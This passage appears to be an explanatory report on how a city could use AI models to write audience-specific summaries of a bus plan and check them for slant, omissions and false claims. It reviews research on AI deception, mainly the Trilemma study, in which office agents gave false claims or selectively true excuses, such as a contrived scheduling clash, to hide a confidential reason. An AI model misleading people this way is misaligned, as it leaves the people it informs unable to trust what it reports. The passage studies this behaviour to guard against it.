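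| Experts' summary on a law blog | 1.2 (3.3) | 4.1 (6.7) | −3.7 (4.5) | −6.2 (4.5) |

The defence lawyer's summaries favour the defence more than the prosecutor's do, as one would expect, but only by one or two points for facts, compared with about seven for reasoning with either judge. Most of the gaps for facts are smaller than their spread. The spread shows how much the result varied between combinations of models, not between court cases, so it doesn't test whether the gap is real. It does mean that a city measuring its own summaries could get a noticeably different result by changing the measuring model.

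Two other results fit less well with the idea that a role makes a summary partisan. The summaries written with no role favoured the defence on facts more than the defence lawyer's did, and the human experts' summaries had the same gap as the defence lawyer's to one decimal place. In private law, the two judging models gave gaps in opposite directions for the plaintiff's lawyer's summaries, 2.2 points in the plaintiff's favour from GPT-4o and 1.9 points against from DeepSeek.

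Cho and colleagues suggest that an ordinary summary may naturally follow the party who is asking for relief or defending against a charge. Another possible explanation is that the defence prompt tells the model to answer the prosecution's objections, so the model has to mention them and brings in unfavourable facts. In the deportation case, o1's defence summary mentions the man's earlier convictions only to argue that they could not have told him how the new sentence would be announced. The procedure can count such a fact as included even though the summary explains it away.

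### What legally trained readers noticed

People noticed the slant more easily. Three annotators with formal Swiss legal training read ten of the decisions, each with nine summaries, and judged whether each summary seemed particularly favourable to the defence or to the plaintiff. They found all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. In line with the models' results, they judged that the lawyers' summaries covered fewer of the key facts than the judge's and the no-role summaries. This was not because the lawyers' summaries were shorter, at least for o1, whose defence summaries averaged 670 words, compared with 337 for its no-role summaries.

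Only five of the ten cases were criminal, so these percentages come from very few texts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement about favourability was 0.47 for criminal cases and 0.28 for private ones. The estimate of their reliability on the coverage of facts was 0.61, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.90, a range that includes no agreement.

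Even so, the contrast with the measured gaps is useful to the city. A notice could mention the 60 posts and then give three sentences of reasons not to worry about them. It would score well on the favourability gap, but a driver would still see at once what it was meant to do.

Redrafting the notice would probably not help. Before the main study, Cho and colleagues had o1 write three summaries for each role and case. Another model, o3-mini, rated each summary's bias from 0 to 10 based on what it left out of the experts' text. The three versions for the same role did not differ significantly. The summaries for judges averaged about 6.5, and those for the various lawyers were about half a point higher. A score of 6.5 for an impartial judge suggests that the scale partly measured ordinary shortening. The rating prompt also stated that the second text supported a particular party, which could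 have raised every score.

Leaving the role out of the prompt may not keep it out of the draft. As a model's history with a user grows, it may infer who the user is and adapt to them, which Cho and colleagues call *stakeholder drift bias*. They did not test whether this happens, but they advise against silently carrying an assumed role from one task to the next. A model that has been answering the union's questions should therefore not write the committee's summary in the same session.

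### Summaries for nobody in particular

A summary written for no named audience can also differ in tone from its source. For *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases.

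For reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, while interviews changed in both directions between negative and neutral. Complete reversals, such as from positive to negative, occurred in at most about 2% of summaries for every model. The models were old and mostly small (GPT-3.5-turbo, two Llama 3 models and Phi-3-mini), so the rates are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

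A summary can be accurate even if its sentiment label differs from the original's. One reviewer praised a tablet's apps and home screens, complained about its storage, and said he was sending it back. GPT-4o-mini labeled his review neutral and the summary negative. But the summary kept both the praise and the return, and many readers would call the original negative too.

The published version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, 2025), reports a higher rate of 26.42%. It adds that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. If that is a relative increase, the absolute change could still be small for products few people wanted anyway. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* attributes the increase to positive framing in the summaries, which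 is a little surprising because summaries in the earlier version more often toned down a reviewer's praise. Because summaries are shorter, they may also leave out complaints that put people off.

The earlier version included no experiment on readers and relied on other researchers' findings that altered headlines can influence group decisions and that experts tend to accept a model's suggestions with little revision. In Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, Alessa suggests that shifts in framing could also matter in summaries of medical documents or of students' profiles in school admissions. Such documents are more like a bus plan than a tablet is, but the suggestion remains untested.

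Alessa and colleagues also tried 18 ways to reduce these and related problems, with modest results for framing. With one of the Llama models:

- A prompt that began "You are an unbiased summarizer" and warned against changing the sentiment reduced changes in the interviews from 21.9% to 21.0%. In the reviews they rose from 14.5% to 15.2%.
- Summarising the beginning, middle and end of each review separately, with equal space for each, made the summaries cover more of the text but left the rate of framing changes at 15.1%.
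- Making negative words less likely during writing brought the rate for reviews down to 13.6%. More of the summaries then favoured the beginning of the review over the middle.

The last method would be a poor choice for the bus plan, since it's hard to tell 60 people they may lose their jobs while avoiding negative words. The second matters less for a record of six rows than for a long report. But summaries tended to resemble the start of a text more than its middle or end, so the city shouldn't assume that a summary of a long record will cover the bottom rows as well as the top ones.

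### When the real reason is confidential

An agent may also know things its user wants kept private. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) put agents in that position in a simulated office. Four employees each had an AI agent, and the agents had to settle who would work on which of two projects. The first project needed Bob and a data scientist. The two available data scientists, Alice and Carol, refused to work with Bob because he had harassed them, but they had told only trusted colleagues why, in private messages. Their agents could read those messages and had instructions not to reveal or hint at them. Another agent kept asking anyone who turned down a project for "the actual obstacle".

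Alice's agent had four options: give a false or misleading reason, reveal the real one, refuse to explain, or give in and accept the project with Bob. An honest professional reason was hard to find because both women were better prepared for that project than for the other. Alice had privately written that she was "substantially underprepared" for the other project.

Taraz and colleagues ran seven open-weight models, whose written reasoning they could read, ten times each. This gave 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol, of which 135 tried to avoid Bob:

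| What the agent did | Agents |
|---|---|
| Made a false claim | 41 |
| Gave a true fact as if it were the real reason | 66 |
| Neither | 28 |

So 107 of the 135 misled their colleagues, although nobody had told them to. Only 8 of the 41 false claims were entirely made up. In most, the agent started from something true, such as a past project, and drew a conclusion it had already read evidence against.

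The researchers call the second row *misdirection*, which doesn't require a false statement. One agent wrote that Alice had done staged rollouts twice and would rather work in depth on the other project this time. She had done two rollouts, but that was not why she wanted the other project. The researchers define deception by what an agent does and make no claim about what it believes or intends.

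In 20 of the 41 cases where the agent made a false claim, it had already written in its reasoning that the claim was false. In 18 of those 20, it then argued the doubt away, for instance by calling the claim a more positive way of putting the same facts.

Instructions to keep information confidential reduced leaks, but more agents misled someone. With no such instruction, 71% of the 140 agents revealed that their user wanted to avoid Bob. An ordinary instruction reduced this to 29% and a strict one to 1%. The share of agents that misled nobody fell from 38% with no instruction to 20% with the ordinary one and 21% with the strict one. In a test with five of the models, the researchers added "never lie" to the strict instruction. Of 100 agents, 28 made false claims, compared with 30 without the addition, and 38 used misdirection, compared with 34. False claims that the agents had not acknowledged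 in their reasoning rose from 9 to 16. With so few models this rise might be chance, but adding "never lie" clearly didn't make the agents honest.

### A true excuse

A second experiment made misdirection easier. A colleague called George asked Alice for an hour's help at four o'clock. Bob then proposed the first meeting of his project for the same time, his only free hour. Alice's agent could accept George's request and then tell everyone that she was busy.

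In 28 of 70 runs, the agent explicitly gave the clash as a reason for not joining Bob's project. GPT-5.6 Sol presented the hour as fixed and used it as a reason in 8 of 10 runs, while Qwen 3.8 Flash did so in one. When Taraz and colleagues ran a comparison in which Alice had no objection to Bob, her agent asked George to reschedule or turned down his time in 58 of 62 runs. The agent therefore seems to have treated the appointment as fixed only when it needed an excuse.

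For 14 runs with open-weight models, another language model read the agent's reasoning up to the point where the agent used the excuse. In all 14, the agent had identified Bob as the real reason, decided not to say so, and chosen the clash as a substitute. In 13, it rejected inventing a reason but considered it honest to give a true one chosen selectively. One agent wrote, "Giving a true-but-incomplete reason is acceptable and standard."

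These results don't give a rate for plan summaries. Taraz and colleagues tested a single scenario and say their figures may not apply to other scenarios. Their agents were also protecting someone from a colleague who had harassed her, and many people would forgive a human assistant for doing the same. An agent describing a bus plan from a public record has no such secret to keep, and no one is pressing it for an explanation.

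The standard of honesty in the 13 runs may carry over. "If ridership grows, no driver's post will go" would easily meet it. An instruction to be truthful is therefore a weak protection against selective reporting, since a model can follow it fully and still leave out the 60% chance of cuts. An instruction to include that chance, with its number, is much harder to satisfy by accident.

The comparison is closer if the city does have a secret. Suppose the department chose to cut the outer routes partly because it is negotiating the sale of a depot there. A rider asks why her route is being cut, and the agent answers that four riders in five will have a shorter wait. That is true and in the record, but the agent gives it in place of a reason it isn't allowed to disclose. Hiding the negotiations from the agent would keep the secret safer, but the rider would be no better informed, because the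 agent would give the same answer without knowing it was incomplete.

### Ways to organise the drafting

The city has several procedures to choose from, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Procedure | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| One prompt per audience, naming a role | Cho and colleagues tested it on court decisions. Readers noticed slant, but the prompts for the lawyers also asked for advocacy. |
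| A fixed record of evidence and a separate presentation plan for each audience | Musicco and colleagues tested it on health predictions. Model judges preferred the results for two audiences out of three. |
| A neutral text that people approve, then a version for each audience | Giabbanelli and Agrawal proposed it for health simulations, but nobody had tested the whole procedure. |
| A prompt that gives only vocabulary and required items | Not tested separately in any of these studies |
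| Identical sentences for the required items in every summary | Not tested in any of these studies |

Writing a neutral text first lets staff correct one document before the model adapts it for four groups. But as with a shared forecast, any mistake they miss will reach all four. If the model drafts each summary directly from the record, its mistakes are more likely to differ between summaries, so comparing the summaries is more likely to reveal them.

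A neutral text also has to leave things out. If it gives one line to the posts and omits that the newest drivers will lose them, the model adapting it for drivers can't restore that fact without the record. The results with no-role prompts also suggest that a text can be slanted even when nobody asked for a slant. An approved text may still be worth the effort for a plan with hundreds of consequences, but the bus record has six rows, which staff can read as quickly as a summary.

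Whether to name the audience is a separate question. Telling the model "You are writing for drivers" is convenient, and it may help the model guess what readers will find confusing. But it also invites the model to guess what they would like to hear. The city already knows what the drivers need, because it has asked them, so the prompt can state that directly:

> Write at most 200 words from version 1 of the record. Readers know the words "post" and "depot" but not "headway". Include the possible loss of posts, the saving and where it comes from, and the injuries on the new corridors. Give the size and probability of each, and say who is affected. Put the posts first. Add no other claims, advice or reassurance.

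A model could easily infer from this that the readers are drivers, so the prompt still contains a clue to the audience even though it no longer includes the instruction to take a side.

An experiment could show how much each part of the prompt matters by independently varying whether it names a role, whether it specifies the vocabulary, and whether it asks for supporting arguments. Testing the eight resulting prompts with one model on the same 200 court decisions would take 1,600 summaries, as many as Cho and colleagues produced. If the slant appeared only when the prompt asked for supporting arguments, the city could name its audiences without much worry.

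Using identical sentences in every summary would restrict the model further. People would write one sentence for each required item, such as the 60% chance that 60 posts are cut, and the model would write only the text around these sentences. The drivers' and the committee's summaries would then give the same figures in the same words. The summaries might read a little stiffly, and the model could still weaken a fixed sentence with the text it wrote around it.

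With the prompt above, a good draft for the drivers might be:

> There is a 60% chance that the new bus network will not attract more riders in its first year, which starts on 1 September. In that case, the city will cut the posts of the 60 most recently hired of its 600 drivers at the start of the second year and keep the other 540. There is a 40% chance that ridership will grow, in which case all 600 drivers will keep their posts. Cutting the 60 posts would save the city 4 million a year in pay. In either case, we expect serious pedestrian injuries on the new corridors to rise from an average of 2 a year to 3, though the evidence for this figure is weak.

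A model might well add an unsupported claim such as "Nine drivers in ten have nothing to worry about." It is true that 540 is nine-tenths of 600, but the record doesn't show that those 540 drivers have no other worries, and they will be driving on the corridors where injuries are expected to rise.

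## Checking each summary against the shared consequence model

A comparison with the record should catch the added sentence about nine drivers in ten, because no row supports it. But a notice with nothing added can still leave its readers badly informed. Suppose the model had written this for the drivers:

> The new bus network starts on 1 September. There is a 40% chance that ridership will grow by a tenth in the first year, in which case all 600 driver posts will stay. No post will go before the second year. We expect serious pedestrian injuries on the new corridors to rise from an average of 2 a year to 3.

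The city can check it in five steps:

1. Split the notice into claims.
2. Test whether each claim follows from the record.
3. Look for every required item.
4. Calculate the favourability gap, which Cho and colleagues used on court summaries.
5. Ask whether a driver's verdict on the plan would survive reading the full record.

The first two steps reveal no errors. The notice contains five claims, about the start date, the chance of growth, the posts if ridership grows, the year without cuts, and the injuries. All five are true according to the record.

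The third step shows that the notice fully covers only one of the drivers' five required items, the injuries. It omits the 60% chance of losing 60 posts, the choice of the newest drivers for the cuts and the source of the saving. It gives the earliest date for any cuts but omits that cuts are more likely than not.

For the fourth step, suppose the city counts the chance of more riders as a welcome item of its own. That makes three, with the safe posts and the year without cuts, and the notice includes them all. Of the three unwelcome items, it includes only the injuries. The gap is

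3/3 − 1/3 = 0.67.

The fifth step depends on the reader. For example, a driver hired last spring might well vote for the plan after reading the notice but against it after reading the record. A city that ran only the second step would have scored this notice five out of five.

### Splitting the text

Each claim should be small enough to be either true or false. "All 600 posts stay if ridership grows, which has a 60% chance" combines a true claim about posts with a false one about ridership. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that models often accepted compound statements like this one when the evidence supported only part of them.

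Language models are good at splitting text into separate claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 long answers. Only one claim misstated the answer it came from, but 13 made no sense on their own, and the model had missed three others.

Splitting a summary into claims doesn't always make the checking more accurate. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), the benefit varies with the length of the text and the strength of the model checking it. Careless splitting can also separate a claim from its condition. For example, dropping "in that case" from "in that case all 600 driver posts will stay" turns an accurate sentence into a false claim. Each claim should therefore keep its condition, its probability and the people it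 concerns.

### Entailment models and judge models

An entailment model takes a source text, called the premise, and a sentence, called the hypothesis. It estimates the probabilities that the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, and these add up to 1. For example, the premise could be "If ridership does not grow in the first year, the city will cut the posts of the 60 most recently hired drivers."

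| Hypothesis | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| If ridership does not grow, 60 drivers will lose their posts. | Supported |
| If ridership does not grow, every driver will keep their post. | Contradicted |
| Drivers who lose their posts will get six months' pay. | Neither |

Only the first sentence should pass. The third is made up, but a checker that looked only for contradictions would pass it. Entailment models mostly work on prose, so the city would first have to turn each row of its table into a sentence, which a simple template can do.

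A *judge model* is a general language model instructed to assess a text. It can read the whole record, follow a definition, work out that an average of 8 minutes comes from waits of 6 and 16, and give a reason for its answer. But its answer can depend on the wording of the question, which is the subject of *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). One prompt in that paper uses a scale from 1 to 5, on which a summary with "minor inaccuracies" can get a 4. If a summary gives a 40% chance of cuts and the record gives 60%, a judge could easily treat the error as minor. It's safer to give the judge one claim at a time and ask only whether the record supports it.

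### How often the checkers are wrong

The best-known public test for these checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets with 29,320 test claims. People labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by a source document. The usual score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that accepted everything would score 50%.

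In November 2026 the best scores were about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51% for their own system, which combines the answers of three commercial models, and 79.45% for its nearest rival, a difference too small to matter. Both are founders of the company that sells GauntletScore, but they fixed the system before testing it, ran the test once and published the system's answers. A year earlier, *HalluGuard* (2025) had listed a general open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, at 77.6%, so the best score can have risen by at most about two points.

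Checkers with similar scores can make different mistakes. GauntletScore accepted 82% of the supported claims and rejected 77% of the unsupported ones. One of its three models, used alone, accepted more of the supported claims (89%) but rejected fewer of the unsupported ones (67%).

At GauntletScore's rates, a notice with five true claims would pass without a false alarm only 37% of the time (0.819⁵), assuming the errors are independent. A false claim would get through 23% of the time. If the city checked four accurate notices with five claims each, it should expect about four false alarms, which someone with a six-row table could settle in a few minutes. The false claims that get through are the bigger problem, because nobody has a reason to recheck them.

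Judge models may do better on the bus plan than these rates suggest, because six short rows should be easier to check than the long news articles and meeting transcripts in the benchmark. In *DocScope* (2026), which tests how models understand long documents, the judges' verdicts on factual consistency agreed closely with people's, scoring between 0.77 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. The city could estimate its own error rate by having someone label a few dozen claims from earlier plans, including some deliberately false ones.

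Long summaries with one wrong detail are especially hard to check. One of the benchmark's datasets pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, 57 of which were unsupported. GauntletScore caught 33 of these and the single model caught 21. Hobbs and Hinson found 15 summaries that their system got right and the single model got wrong. Reading the summary one sentence at a time helped in eight of those cases.

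### Numbers, conditions and doubts

Ordinary code seems better than a language model for comparing numbers, but it has to be written carefully. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. On the benchmark, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. A similar rule for the bus plan could reject the average wait of 8 minutes because no row contains an 8. It could also accept "60% of posts will go", since 60 appears in the record both as a percentage and as a number of posts.

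*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a stricter rule for clinical summaries that compares the value and unit for the same item in both texts, along with rules for reversed negatives and mutually exclusive statements. The bus record already lists which outcomes can't occur together, so code could flag a notice promising both 600 posts and a saving of 4 million a year.

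Conditions and doubts are harder to check because a claim can lose them and still look accurate. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that is told "someone said Alice was promoted" and stores Alice's promotion as a fact. The assistant has invented nothing, and Kwon argues that ordinary factuality scores would count the stored version as correct.

Kwon tested whether lists of words could find the phrases that matter, using sentences that other researchers had annotated:

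| What the list looks for | Share of real cases found | Share of its finds that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 94% | 89% |
| Conditions, such as "if" | 67% | 61% |
| Hedges, such as "may" | 66% | 89% |
| Attribution, such as "she said" | 49% | 91% |

English has only a few ways to say "not" but countless ways to express doubt, so no list of hedges is ever complete. On a smaller sample, asking a language model about one sentence at a time raised the share of hedges found from 62% to 79%, and the share of attributions from 45% to 60%.

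Language models did worse when they had to compare two texts. A real system had written 44 memories, 20 of them faulty. Two judge models found 30% and 50% of the faults, while Kwon's word-based tool found 95%, though about one in four of its alarms was false. On phrases chosen to defeat the tool's word lists, a judge model scored 92% and the tool 58%. The samples are small and come from Kwon, who wrote the tool, but the results suggest using both methods.

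The drivers' notice leaves out two doubts of this kind. The record gives low confidence to both the 40% chance of growth and the rise in injuries. The city can require a fixed phrase, such as "the evidence for this figure is weak", next to any claim from a row with low confidence, so that a short program can check for those exact words instead of searching for every possible hedge. For conditions, the city can ask a judge a direct question, such as the one in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) about whether a summary presents speculative or conditional information as certain.

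### Summaries of clinical trials for three audiences

Medical writers often have to describe one trial to several groups. In *Faithful by Design* (July 2026), Williams had three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) summarize 200 completed trials in cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes. Each model wrote three summaries of each trial, for a total of 1,800: one for healthcare providers, one for patients, and one for payers, who decide which treatments to cover. Williams instructed the models to write 150 to 200 words, use only information from the trial's record, and acknowledge missing data.

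One person then rated 51 summaries against their records on six measures, from 1 for a clear fault to 3 for full faithfulness. The summaries did worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, even though the model had been told to use only the record. Accuracy of facts and figures came next at 2.29, and balance between good and bad findings scored 2.71.

Williams also scored each sentence of all 1,800 summaries with a small entailment model and averaged the scores for each summary. The averages barely correlated with the annotator's ratings for unsupported claims (−0.06). Williams explains that a plausible addition can get a high entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record.

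A good entailment model should classify such an addition as "neither", so the fault may lie with this model and with the averaging. The average scores were only 0.16 to 0.25 out of 1, which suggests that the model failed to detect support for many accurate sentences. One invented sentence among eight also barely changes an average. The result is a good reason not to rely on an average score from a small model, but it doesn't show that claim-by-claim entailment checks are useless.

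In a second round, the models also received ten related abstracts from medical journals with each trial. Average entailment rose by 0.0125, and the share of sentences that counted as supported rose by 1.3 percentage points. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even such a small change was statistically significant. Nobody rated the new summaries by hand, so it's unclear whether they contained fewer unsupported claims.

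No audience got systematically more faithful summaries than the others, although summaries for patients tended to have slightly more unsupported claims. But there were only 51 ratings, about 17 per audience if evenly spread, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Williams scored each summary against its trial's record and never compared the three audiences' summaries of the same trial with one another.

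### Looking for what is missing

Asking a judge model whether anything important is missing from a notice is a poor way to find omissions.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested LLM judges on notes that AI systems write from conversations between doctors and patients. They made pairs of notes in which the faulty version had lost, altered or added one fact, then measured how often a judge gave that version the lower score, with 50% as chance. Across eight versions of the judge, the faulty note scored lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing. Two versions flagged about 40% of the notes with a missing fact, but they also flagged 32% of the perfect notes.

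Judges did better when a model first listed the facts in the conversation, about 39 on average, and the judge then decided whether the note contained each one. This raised the result for missing facts to 79% on held-out notes. Giving the judge a similar list but asking for one overall score raised it only from 57% to 63%, so most of the gain came from asking about each fact separately.

How the program combines the answers also matters. An overall percentage hardly separates perfect notes, which contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, from notes with an omission, which contained 92.9%. When Fox and colleagues instead flagged any note that lacked a critical fact, they caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, compared with 7.6% using the percentage at the same false alarm rate of 2.1%.

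Even 20.6% is low. Across the full set, the rule caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission. A single longer prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check them caught 36.9% but raised more false alarms. People may not do much better without a list. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions.

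The city has an easier job because the drivers have already said which facts would change their vote. *OmitEHR* (2026) separates deciding whether a fact belongs in a summary from checking whether the summary contains it. The city only needs to do the second, using five closed questions such as "Does the notice give a 60% chance that 60 of the 600 posts will go?" LLM judges seem to be good at this kind of matching. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), GPT-4o scored 0.94 for matching facts and 0.77 for verifying them, although the two scores use different measures.

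The city still has to define what counts as present. "Some posts may go" mentions the cuts but not how many there would be, how likely they are or who would be affected. Fox and colleagues found that two models hardly agreed on how serious a missing fact was until they received written criteria, which raised their agreement from 0.18 to 0.66 out of 1. The city could label each item *present*, *partial* or *absent*, and use *present* only if the notice gives the item's size, its probability and the people affected.

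A newer method avoids asking a judge at all. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change one fact in the source and measure how much less likely a language model then finds the summary. If X is the original source, X′ the altered one and S the summary, the score is

ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′),

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's words. For the bus plan, someone could change the 60 posts in the record to 90. A notice that mentioned 60 posts should become less likely, and one that left them out should hardly change.

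Karkehabadi and colleagues tried this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one of each pair had lost a reason, qualification, quantity or similar detail. The best version ranked a summary with an omission as more suspicious than one without it 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 64% for an entailment check. But the method also responds to rewording that doesn't change a fact's meaning. After correcting a simpler version for this, the researchers got only 59% to 62%. The method is promising for long records, but the city's five questions are simpler and easier to explain to a driver.

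### Slant and emphasis

Once a notice contains every required item, the favourability gap is mainly useful for checking the optional ones. For example, a notice for a plan with fifty consequences could include the five required items and then add ten optional ones that are all favourable.

With three items on each side, the gap can move only in steps of a third, so a pass mark of 0.1 would have the same effect as a pass mark of zero. The gap also depends on how the city counts items. Suppose a notice leaves out the year without cuts but is otherwise the same as the one above. If the city counts three welcome items, the gap is 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. If it counts the chance of growth and the safe posts as one item, the gap is 1/2 − 1/3 = 0.17. The city should fix the list of items, and label each as welcome or unwelcome to the audience, before anyone drafts a notice.

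The gap can't measure emphasis, because it counts an item the same whether it appears in the first line or the last. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) argue in *Frame In, Frame Out* that the usual ways of evaluating summaries largely overlook framing through selective emphasis and omission. They found that news summaries by language models often contained more framing than summaries by people.

A judge model can assess emphasis, such as whether a summary reflects the relative importance of the main points, but it needs information about what matters to the readers. The drivers care most about their jobs. A program can check whether the job cuts come first, as the drafting prompt required, but a person should decide whether the surrounding sentences downplay them.

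### Whether the reader's verdict would survive

The last step tests the notice on its readers. It applies the idea behind monotonic explanations, that nothing else in the record should change the reader's mind. There seems to be no published test of this on summaries of a plan, but a small version is easy to run:

1. Ask about twenty drivers to read the notice and say how they would vote.
2. Give them the full record, with someone on hand to explain it.
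3. Ask them again, and ask anyone who has changed their mind which fact did it.

If several drivers name the same fact, it belongs on the list of required items, and the notice needs another draft. A notice has also failed if it frightened drivers into opposing a plan they would otherwise accept.

The 60 newest drivers make up a tenth of the workforce, so a random group of ten would have about a 35% chance of including none of them. The city should deliberately invite some of them and look at their answers separately.

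People may also stick to their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent, which would make the notice seem better than it is. The city could instead give the notice to one group and the record to another, but that would require many more readers. With 20 drivers in each group, a difference of 30 percentage points in the vote could still be due to chance.

For minor plans, a judge model could replace the readers. A prompt in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) has a judge infer what someone who read only a summary would believe, then compare that belief with a given claim. The judge answers that the two match, that they differ, that the summary leaves the matter open, or that the summary doesn't mention it. For the claim that the newest drivers would be the ones to go, the correct answer is that the notice above doesn't mention it. This answer shows what a driver would fail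 to learn from the notice, but not how the driver would vote.

### Pass marks and the people who apply them

| Step | Pass mark | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Every claim keeps its condition, probability and affected group | A model splits the text, and a person checks a sample |
| Claims | The record supports every claim | An automatic checker goes first, and a person rules on anything it flags |
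| Required items | Every item is present in full | A judge model answers one question per item, and a person confirms the answers |
| Favourability gap | Zero, or a written reason for the difference | A program calculates it, and a person assesses the reason |
| Reader's verdict | No more than one reader in ten changes their vote | Members of the audience |

The figure of one in ten matches the threshold suggested earlier for required items.

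Every claim in a summary has to be true for the summary to pass, because 19 true claims don't make up for a false one about somebody's job. People tend to be more forgiving when they judge a summary as a whole. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, compared people's overall verdicts on summaries with five models' verdicts on each sentence. On two of four benchmarks, people's verdicts followed the average sentence more closely than the worst one, whichever model rated the sentences. The other two benchmarks showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

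In one of those benchmarks, all five models objected to the same sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful. An annotator reviewed a sample of 28 objections and agreed with 22. The benchmark comes from LLM-AggreFact, so some of the checkers' apparent mistakes there may be mistakes in the labels. City staff should therefore rule on each claim separately rather than sign off on a whole notice after one reading.

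An automatic checker usually gives a score, so the city also has to choose a passing threshold. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets its threshold from claims that already have labels. The city could similarly collect 99 false claims from earlier drafts and record the checker's score for each. If it accepts a new claim only when the claim scores higher than the fifth-highest of those 99, a new false claim has at most a 5% chance of passing. To pass, the false claim would have to rank among the top five of 100 false claims, and it is equally likely to have any rank.

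This guarantee holds only if the new false claims are like the old ones, so the city would have to collect fresh examples whenever it changed the drafting model. A strict threshold also rejects more true claims, which gives staff more to read. The four notices for the bus plan would contain perhaps twenty claims in total, and one person could check them all against the record in an afternoon. An agent that produces a plan every day would need the automatic checker, but a person should still read every claim about who might lose a job.

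## Checking the summaries against one another

A union official who has all four notices may have no reliable record to check them against. The agent may never have written one, the city may keep it secret, or the union may suspect that somebody adjusted it. She can still check whether any single forecast would make every notice true. If none would, at least one notice contains a false claim, whatever the city expects.

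If the city has checked every notice against its record without mistakes, comparing the notices with one another can't reveal anything new, because summaries that follow from the same record are always compatible. But checkers make mistakes, and a false claim they miss may still contradict another notice.

Passing the comparison proves less than failing it, because a pass shows only that some forecast fits the notices. The city may believe a different forecast.

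### Two outcomes that are both "likely"

Suppose the drivers read in their notice that all 600 posts are likely to stay, and the committee reads in its summary that the city is likely to save 4 million a year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, following the scale in its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

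The saving is the drivers' pay, so only one of the two outcomes can happen, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. On the IPCC's scale, they add up to at least 132%.

Someone who believed both notices could accept a pair of bets that is certain to lose her money. She should be willing to pay at least 66 cents for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if all the posts stay, and the same for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the city saves the money. If she buys both at that price, she spends 1.32 dollars. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 32 cents whatever happens to ridership. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) sets out Bruno de Finetti's theorem, published in the 1930s, that stated probabilities allow a Dutch book exactly when no single forecast fits them all.

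The official needs to know where the saving comes from, which may not be in either notice. If the city could save 4 million on fuel, it could also keep every post, and the two claims would be compatible. But if the city gave this answer, it would have to show her the fuel budget.

### Three depots

Comparing the notices two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose a later plan also closes some of the city's three depots, North, East and South:

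- The drivers read that exactly one of North and East will close.
- The finance committee reads that exactly one of East and South will close.
- The corridor residents read that exactly one of North and South will close.

Any two of these statements can be true together. The drivers' and the committee's statements are both true if only East closes, or if North and South close and East stays open. The residents' statement is false in both cases, because neither of their depots, North and South, closes in the first case and both close in the second.

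No other plan would satisfy all three statements either. Each depot appears in two of them, so adding up the closures in all three counts every closure twice and must give an even total, but the statements require a total of three.

Ernst Specker told the same puzzle as a parable, which *Contextuality beyond the Kochen-Specker theorem* (2016) reprints. A seer sets three boxes in front of each man who wants to marry his daughter. The suitor predicts which boxes contain a gem, and must then open two that he predicted were both full or both empty. He always fails, because any two boxes he opens turn out to contain exactly one gem between them. As *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (2010) points out, the seer could arrange this with a hidden mechanism that moves gems in and out of the closed boxes. The trick depends on nobody opening all three boxes together. Similarly, the depot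 notices look consistent to anyone who has seen only two of them.

The three notices still conflict if each gives its statement a probability of 80%. In every possible outcome, either two of the statements are true or none is, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 200%, but here they total 240%. Someone who paid 80 cents for a 1-dollar ticket on each statement would spend 2.40 dollars and get back at most 2. If each notice gave a probability of 66% instead, all three could be consistent with a single forecast.

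### The general test

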